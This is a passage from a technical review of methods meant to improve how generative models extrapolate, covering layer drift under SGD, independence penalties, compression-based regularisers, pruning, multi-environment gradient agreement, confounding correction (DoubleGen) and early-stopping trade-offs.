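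Tsakonas and colleagues also give a proof that the extra loss makes invalid conditions detectable, but the proof has a gap. They show that a path must bend if its velocity differs enough from the constant velocity between its own endpoints. However, the extra loss only pushes the velocity away from the training target u. A model could therefore satisfy this loss with a straight path to the wrong place, and the path score would not detect the error. The experiments suggest that this seldom happened.

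The tests also differ from extrapolation because a picture of a shoe has no correct house number, so the model can only reject the request, whereas there is a correct answer after a real intervention, such as a change in gravity. A detector that flags everything unfamiliar would also flag a model that had extrapolated correctly.

### Varying the training itself

Disagreement between separately trained models was the most useful warning from ordinary training, and it can be large. Sethi and colleagues trained ten diffusion models to draw an arrow at a requested angle. They trained the models on every whole degree from 45° to 315° and tested them on the remaining angles around 0°. The ten runs differed only in the random seed, which normally sets the initial weights and the order of the training pictures.

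All ten models were accurate at the training angles and at angles between them. Outside that range, four had average errors below 2°, three had errors of 8° to 15°, and three had errors above 30°. So the data, architecture and optimiser did not determine how well a model extrapolated.

This result fits poorly with the simplest form of each of the three views. Without any special penalty, gradient training found a solution that extrapolates in four of ten runs, so it can find one, but not reliably. Data and architecture clearly did not fully determine the outcome, which also depended on chance. The result also does not look like completed drift. That would bring every run of the toy models to essentially the same balanced solution, but the arrow models ended up far apart. However, the arrow models may not have trained for long enough, or a large network may have many separate sets of solutions,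 each with its own balanced point.

Architecture still had a large effect. A U-Net, a convolutional network common in diffusion models, scored 11.2% on the withheld angles, the same as always drawing the nearest training angle, while the ten original models averaged 68.0%. Smaller differences are hard to interpret. Flow matching averaged 51.0%, but the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance, because that average came from only three runs and the original models' scores had a standard deviation of 29 points.

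Few experiments vary the length of training, and those that do have not found that longer training improves extrapolation. Kang and colleagues report similar performance after 100,000 and 300,000 steps. In *COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual puzzles that require new combinations of known rules, extra training steps did not improve performance. Neither experiment tracked a model that already extrapolated well to see whether it got worse with more training.

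Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) found a kind of decline in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*. They trained diffusion models on separate sets of 1,024 face photographs and compared the faces that pairs of models produced from the same noise. Early in training the faces became more alike, but later they diverged, and each model's faces moved closer to its own training examples. The divergence began while the loss on new photographs was still falling, so the usual measure of progress did not reveal it.

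Garnier-Brun and colleagues found the same effect in a simple model without any training, so SGD is not needed to explain it. They attribute it to the order of learning. Networks learn coarse features first, in much the same way from any sample, and fine features later, when they rely more on individual examples. This may be another reason Besserve and colleagues' face generator got worse with longer training, since most of the damage appeared in its fine layer.

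None of these experiments compares optimisers or noise levels on a task that involves extrapolation. The arrow task would be a good place to start, because some of its models already extrapolate. Researchers could continue training copies of each of the four successful models with SGD and Adam, at several batch sizes and learning rates, and measure accuracy on the withheld angles while checking that the fit to the training angles stayed the same. If drift is harmful here, accuracy on the withheld angles should fall, and fall faster at high learning rates, whereas all the copies should behave alike if the optimiser is unimportant.

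Training from scratch would require many more runs. If scores vary as much as they did in the original ten runs, researchers would need about 60 runs of each optimiser to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two optimisers. Giving both the same sets of initial weights might reduce that number. Researchers could also vary the order of the pictures separately to see whether the initial weights or the order affects the scores more.

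The arrow task tests only new requests, but the argument about SGD is about changes to a layer inside the model. To test that argument, researchers could train a generator on pictures of simple faces drawn by a program that sets the spacing and shape of the eyes in separate stages. At regular intervals during training, they would stretch one of the generator's layers and compare the resulting picture with the program's picture of the same eyes set further apart. Unlike a stretched photograph, the program's picture would show the correct result.

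## Training changes meant to improve extrapolation

All the pairs in a solution set fit the training data equally well, so a training method needs something besides fit to favour the true pair. It can add an assumption about how mechanisms relate, a preference for certain internal structures, or data from other environments. It can also try to stop training before the model drifts away from a good solution.

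### Penalising dependence between layers

Besserve and colleagues designed a penalty to counteract the drift directly. For two kernels it is

[mean( |k₂|² · ( |k₁|² / mean(|k₁|²) − 1 ) )]²,

where the means run over all frequencies except zero. This equals (ρ − 1)² times the square of mean(|k₂|²), so it is zero when the spectral density ratio ρ is 1. Training alternates between an ordinary SGD step on the fit and a gradient step on the penalty, which changes only the second kernel.

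The inner bracket is positive at frequencies where the first kernel is stronger than average. When ρ is above 1, a penalty step weakens the second kernel at those frequencies and strengthens it at the others. The next SGD steps restore the fit by adjusting both kernels.

The method needs no labels or second environment. But the researcher has to choose a family of interventions and a property of the output, and the true mechanisms must have a ratio of 1 for that choice.

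Besserve and colleagues tried two penalty strengths in their 200 simulations, and the stronger one brought the ratio to 1 faster. They also measured how closely the learned kernels matched the true ones, ignoring overall scale. This is nearly a test of extrapolation, because in this model only kernels that match the true ones up to scale respond correctly to stretching.

The penalty brought the kernels closer to the true ones than SGD alone did, but the match got worse again after very many iterations. Besserve and colleagues conclude that the penalty may compensate for the drift only temporarily. They suggest using it for a limited time or adding penalties based on other ratios.

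### Why one ratio is not enough

To extrapolate correctly, a kernel must have the right relative strength at every frequency, but the ratio is a single number averaged over all frequencies. In the diagonal model with four coordinates, the data leave four scales free, one per coordinate. One combination is the overall scale, which is harmless, and fixing the ratio removes another. The noise can still move the weights away from the true pair in the two remaining directions while the ratio stays at 1, which would explain why the simulations eventually got worse.

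Adding more ratios would help only if they measured properties that give some frequencies more weight than others. The swapped model, which has the two true stages in the wrong order, outputs a_gk · b_k instead of a_k · b_gk. Over all interventions, these are the same lists of numbers in a different order. So any property that ignores the order of the coordinates, as total power does, has the same ratio for both models.

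The penalty can even make extrapolation worse. In the earlier example, the true stages are a = (1, 2, 1, 2) and b = (1, 1, 2, 2), and SGD's balanced solution is (1, 1.41, 1.41, 2) in both stages. Suppose training has already reached the balanced solution and someone then switches on the penalty, with small steps, no noise and enough fitting steps in between to keep the products right. A numerical calculation, which does not come from the paper, gives a final pair of about

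a = (1.39, 1.57, 1.57, 1.48) and b = (0.72, 1.28, 1.28, 2.71).

Its ratio is 1, as intended, but its squared errors over the three interventions total about 20, compared with about 10 for the balanced solution.

The second and third coordinates have identical weights at the balanced solution, so the penalty changes them identically and cannot recover the difference between them. Because the penalty adjusts only the second stage, it reaches a ratio of 1 mainly by making that stage almost flat. A flat stage is uncorrelated with anything, even if it is wrong. The same steps would have helped if the true second stage had been flat.

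The simulations had a better starting point because they began with the true kernels plus noise. The penalty therefore seems more useful for preserving a good solution than for finding one. The fine layer of the penalised face generator deteriorated less than that of the ordinary one, which is consistent with this interpretation but doesn't prove it.

### Rewarding activity that is easy to compress

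Sheppard and colleagues start from the orderly hidden maps of Picbreeder's networks. They train a second network, which they call a *unified factored organizer*, to compress the first network's hidden activity, because regular patterns are easier to compress than irregular ones. The organizer is an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input after passing it through a narrow layer. In the butterfly experiments, this layer had only two or four units.

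The main network minimises

task loss + λ · reconstruction error,

so it has to fit the data with activity that the autoencoder can rebuild. The weight λ starts at zero and rises gradually, because a strong penalty early on could prevent the network from fitting the data at all. The method also rescales each hidden unit's activity to mean 0 and variance 1 before compression. Otherwise the network could reduce the penalty simply by shrinking its activity.

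The autoencoder also learns, but only from the activity it already reconstructs best. If it learned the irregular patterns too, the main network would be under less pressure to change them. In one version of the butterfly experiment, the autoencoder learned from the quarter of each map's pixels that it reconstructed best.

One of the two main versions compresses a single unit's activity across all inputs, which for a picture is that unit's whole map. The other compresses a whole layer's activity for one input. The first is closer to the original idea but hard to use on large problems, because it requires a fixed position for every possible input.

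The two versions made the butterfly's maps more regular in different ways. The first gave many units nearly the same map, while the second produced many maps that emphasised the butterfly's main shape. Both networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Badly chosen settings led to a poor picture.

The other experiment concerned *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97. They ran each method with eight random seeds and counted the training steps until the network solved at least 99% of the other half.

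With weight decay alone, the median was 98,000 steps. The best version of the organizer, which compressed attention weights, reduced this to 8,000, about 12 times faster. The other three versions took 13,000, 31,000 and 48,000 steps, and one of the slowest version's eight runs failed. All four were slower when the autoencoder learned from all activity instead of only the activity it rebuilt best.

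An autoencoder with fixed random weights also helped in some cases. When it compressed whole layers, it reduced the median to 33,000 steps for attention weights and 41,000 for ordinary hidden units. So part of the benefit may come from forcing activity through a narrow layer, whether or not the autoencoder has learned what regular activity looks like. The speed-up is also measured in steps rather than computation, and each step with an organizer takes more computation.

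The test problems are new pairs of familiar numbers, so solving them is closer to learning withheld combinations than to predicting the effect of an intervention. Neither experiment tested how the output responds to sweeping a weight or changing a layer. More symmetrical maps make it plausible that the butterfly would respond sensibly to such changes, but Sheppard and colleagues did not check.

In the diagonal model, the organizer could not help. Hidden unit k holds b_k Z_k, and rescaling it to variance 1 removes b_k, which is what the drift changes. The true pair, the balanced solution and the swapped pair therefore all have the same reconstruction error. The rescaling is still needed to stop the network from lowering that error just by changing the scale of its activity. Convolutions differ because changing a kernel's shape changes the pattern of activity as well as its size, but a more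 compressible pattern would not necessarily be the true one.

### Choosing the depth and removing similar units

Do and colleagues change the architecture instead of the loss. Their method, similarity-based pruning, compares the maps of all units in a layer. It finds the unit most similar to each one and, if the two are similar enough, removes one at random. The remaining network then trains further, and the process can repeat.

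Two maps count as "similar enough" when their cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones, exceeds 1 divided by the number of active units. In a layer with 20 active units, that threshold is only 0.05, so the method removes far more than duplicates. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, a factor of 16, which is what halving the number of units in every layer twice would give.

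The pruned network had clearer and more symmetrical maps than the original, but the effect depended heavily on depth. For the skull, the best network had 12 layers, and the orderly structure disappeared with 11 or 13.

Do and colleagues predict the best depth for each new picture from how well it compresses as a PNG file, to avoid trying every depth. Complicated pictures compress less and tend to need more layers. The prediction has a margin of six layers either way, which narrows the search, but if missing by one layer is enough to lose the structure, a researcher still has to test up to 13 depths. Such a narrow peak might also partly reflect luck, and repeating each depth with many random starts would show whether it does.

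On their AI-judged test of single weights, standard pruning methods scored zero, while networks pruned by similarity scored above zero. But the lowest scores for these networks were 0.05 for the skull and 0.07 for the butterfly and the apple, so most weights still failed. Scores were higher with optimisers that fitted the picture more closely. Muon, which evens out the sizes of the different directions in each update, scored higher than Adam.

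The meaning of these numbers is unclear because the description of the test doesn't match the printed prompt. In the description, a weight passes if the AI model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture still shows the same object, but the printed question is whether the picture has changed in a meaningful way, so "yes" would mean nearly the opposite. The zeros for standard pruning methods could therefore mean either that every change ruined the picture or that no change had a meaningful effect. The test also adds 0.5 to every weight in these pictures, which is a much bigger disturbance for a small weight than for a large one.

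In a simpler experiment without an AI judge, Do and colleagues trained small networks to draw any combination of three stripe patterns and checked whether hidden units specialised in single stripes. The share of random starts that led to specialised units was highest in networks six units wide. Gradient descent, Adam and Muon all did best at the same width and depth, but Muon produced specialised units most often and Adam least often. Every step used the full dataset, so these differences arose without minibatch noise.

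Their explanation for the best width and depth is weaker than this result. They argue that nearly all solutions at that size are orderly, so training will almost always find one. But in their own table, the predicted share for three stripes is only 0.26%.

The networks trained on all eight possible combinations of the three stripes, so the experiment could not test extrapolation. Withholding one combination from training would be an easy way to test whether networks with specialised units do better on unseen combinations.

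In networks trained with noise, pruning might also remove parallel channels that protect a layer from drift, or duplicate channels that make drift easier. Pruning a generator and then continuing to train it could show which effect is larger.

### Using agreement between environments

Data from a second environment can rule out wrong pairs in the diagonal model if the model is given information about how the environments differ. When nobody knows how they differ, researchers need another way to use the data. *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) proposes changing a weight only if the gradients from different environments would move it in the same direction.

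Suppose most smiling people wear lipstick in one collection of photographs, and most do not in a smaller one. Ordinary training averages the two gradients, giving the larger collection more weight, so it strengthens the link between smiling and lipstick. The agreement rule leaves the link unchanged because the two gradients point in opposite directions. Applying the rule requires knowing which environment each example came from, but not what caused the difference.

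The same caution can block useful steps. Suppose the diagonal model has reached the balanced solution for the original environment, and training then adds data from the intervention g = 2. Without noise, the gradients from the original environment are all zero, because the model already fits those data. They can't agree with any direction, so no weight moves and the model keeps the wrong mechanisms. Adding the two losses would push the weights away from that solution.

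Noise would loosen this, because the first environment's gradients would then point in the right direction about half the time. But as soon as the weights moved, the fit to that environment would worsen and its gradients would start to oppose the move. The rule is therefore better suited to preventing a network from learning a misleading pattern than to correcting a wrong division between layers.

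### Correcting for who received an intervention

Data on an intervention can be misleading about its effect when the people who received it differ in other ways from those who did not, a problem called confounding. In *DoubleGen*, Luedtke and Fukumizu (2025) ask what the celebrity photographs in CelebA would look like if everyone smiled.

Training only on the smiling faces gives a biased answer. About 56% of the smiling celebrities wear lipstick, compared with 38% of those not smiling and 47% overall. Making everyone smile should not change who wears lipstick, so the correct share is 47%, but the model would learn 56%.

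DoubleGen corrects this with two helper models. One estimates how likely a person with attributes x is to smile. The other generates a smiling picture ŷ for a person with those attributes. If ℓ is the usual loss of a generative model on one picture, the corrected loss for a real picture y is

s · w(x) · [ℓ(y) − ℓ(ŷ)] + ℓ(ŷ),

where s is 1 if the person is smiling and 0 otherwise, and w(x) is 1 divided by the estimated chance of smiling.

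This works if either the picture generator or the weights are right. If the generator is right, ℓ(y) and ℓ(ŷ) have the same average among smiling people with the same attributes, so the bracket averages to zero whatever the weights are. That leaves ℓ(ŷ) averaged over everyone. If the weights are right instead, the weighted smiling people represent the whole population, so the two ℓ(ŷ) terms cancel on average. That leaves the correctly weighted loss on real smiling pictures.

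DoubleGen trains the helpers on one half of the data, applies them to the other half, and then swaps the halves, to keep the helpers' errors from correlating with the final model's errors. Luedtke and Fukumizu prove that the helpers add an error proportional to the product of their squared errors, so halving the error of both reduces this added error to a sixteenth.

The guarantee requires that the recorded attributes include everything that affects both the intervention and the outcome. Every kind of person must also have some chance of receiving the intervention. The first condition cannot be verified from the data alone.

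In the face experiment, the distance between DoubleGen's faces and the target was 0.86, on a scale where training only on smiling faces gives 1. The distance stayed at 0.86 when the researchers deliberately spoiled the picture generator, while the distance for a method that relied on that generator alone rose to 1.90. When they spoiled the estimated chance of smiling instead, DoubleGen's distance was 0.85. When they spoiled both, it was 1.01, so the correction no longer helped on this measure.

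DoubleGen was also tested by fine-tuning a language model on product reviews, using an artificial intervention whose correct result was known. Ordinary training produced far too few book reviews. DoubleGen roughly halved the error in the distribution of ratings, but using the weights alone reduced it further when the weights were correct.

Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, extend this approach to interventions with many possible values, such as the dose of a drug. Weighting is harder there, because some doses are so rare that dividing by their estimated probability gives enormous, unstable weights. Their method learns the weights directly. It chooses a weight α for each dose to minimise

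(average of α² over the observed doses) − 2 · (average of α over the target doses).

Suppose 80% of patients received a low dose and 20% a high one, and the target is an even split. The expression is 0.8α_L² + 0.2α_H² − α_L − α_H, which is lowest at α_L = 0.625 and α_H = 2.5. These values equal 0.5/0.8 and 0.5/0.2, but the method finds them without dividing by an estimated probability.

Kim and colleagues also add a penalty that uses data from several environments. They assume that some summary of a person's attributes and the intervention predicts the outcome in the same way in every environment, and they penalise models whose predictions also depend on the environment. This is close to the independence of mechanisms, since the mechanism for the outcome stays the same while the population changes. They prove an error bound for the combined method, but it depends heavily on the assumption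 that such a summary exists, and a summary that works in every observed environment could still fail in a new one.

These methods address a different problem from stretching a layer. Predicting a world in which everyone smiles, which never appears in the data, means combining observed cases in the right proportions rather than predicting the effect of a change that nobody has seen. For this, every kind of person must have some chance of appearing in the data with a smile.

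Correcting the loss would not stop harmful drift inside a generator either. DoubleGen's loss depends only on what the model generates, so it is the same for the true pair and the balanced solution, which generate the same data. The correction changes which distribution the model learns, but not how the model divides the computation between its layers.

### Stopping earlier, larger batches and less weight decay

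The theory of drift suggests some changes that need no new loss or data. One is to stop training soon after the model fits the data, which should preserve most of the initial imbalance. In the two-number model with minibatches of B examples, each step removes a fraction of about 4r²σ²/B of the imbalance. The error in the product ab shrinks by a fraction of about 2r(a² + b²) per step, which is usually much larger. With a = 2, b = 0.5, r = 0.01, σ = 1 and B = 1, the error halves in about eight steps and the imbalance in about 1,700.

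Larger batches should also help, but only if the learning rate stays the same. For a fixed number of passes through the data, doubling the batch size halves both the number of steps and the drift per step, so the total drift falls to a quarter. But researchers often raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, and doubling the learning rate quadruples the drift per step, which exactly cancels the benefit.

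Weight decay can also undo the benefit. In plain SGD, a weight decay of λ removes a fraction of about 2rλ of the imbalance per step. This is more than the noise removes when λ is above 2rσ²/B, which is only 0.0002 for r = 0.01, σ = 1 and B = 100. Increasing the batch size may therefore achieve little unless the researcher also reduces the weight decay.

The face generator that Besserve and colleagues studied got worse with longer training, which is some evidence for stopping early, although drift may not have been the cause. Stopping early would have been a mistake for the image generators that Park and colleagues studied, because some abilities appeared only late in training.

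In the grokking experiments, stopping training once the model fitted its data would have prevented generalisation, and removing weight decay greatly delayed it. In one run with weight decay, Sheppard and colleagues' transformer fitted its training problems in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve new ones. Its accuracy on the new problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps in between. Without weight decay, the median time to solve the new problems rose from 98,000 steps to 1.255 million.

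The weight decay in those runs would also have been enough to balance the two-number model. AdamW, the version of Adam they used, shrank every weight by 0.003% per step. If the other updates had left the imbalance alone, it would have halved about every 11,600 steps, and only about 0.3% would have remained after 98,000 steps. The same shrinkage can therefore help with modular division, where a simple shared rule is the right answer, and ruin the result in the diagonal model, where it removes an imbalance that the true stages have.

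These changes also preserve only what training has already found, so if the starting weights lead to the wrong pair, stopping early preserves the wrong pair. Researchers usually choose when to stop by watching the loss on new examples from the same distribution, but that loss is the same for every pair in the solution set, so they cannot use it to tell when the pair is right. They would need at least a few correct answers for interventions, which they could also use as training data.

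The table compares the methods.

| Method | Information needed | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence penalty (Besserve and colleagues) | A family of interventions and a property with a true ratio of 1 | Kernels closer to the truth in toy simulations, for a time | One ratio leaves many wrong pairs |
| Unified factored organizer (Sheppard and colleagues) | No extra data, but careful tuning | More regular maps; about 12 times fewer steps on modular division | No test of interventions |
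| Depth and similarity-based pruning (Do and colleagues) | The right depth for each picture | More symmetrical maps | Unclear score; very sensitive to depth |
| Agreement between environments | Environment labels | In the diagonal model, a calculation shows it can get stuck | Can block useful steps |
| Correction for confounding (Luedtke and Fukumizu; Kim and colleagues) | Recorded interventions and all confounders | Error bounds; better faces and reviews with DoubleGen | Does not affect the division between layers |
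| Earlier stopping, larger batches, less weight decay | Some correct answers for interventions, to choose the settings | Mixed: longer training hurt a face generator but helped on other tasks | Cannot turn a wrong solution into a right one |
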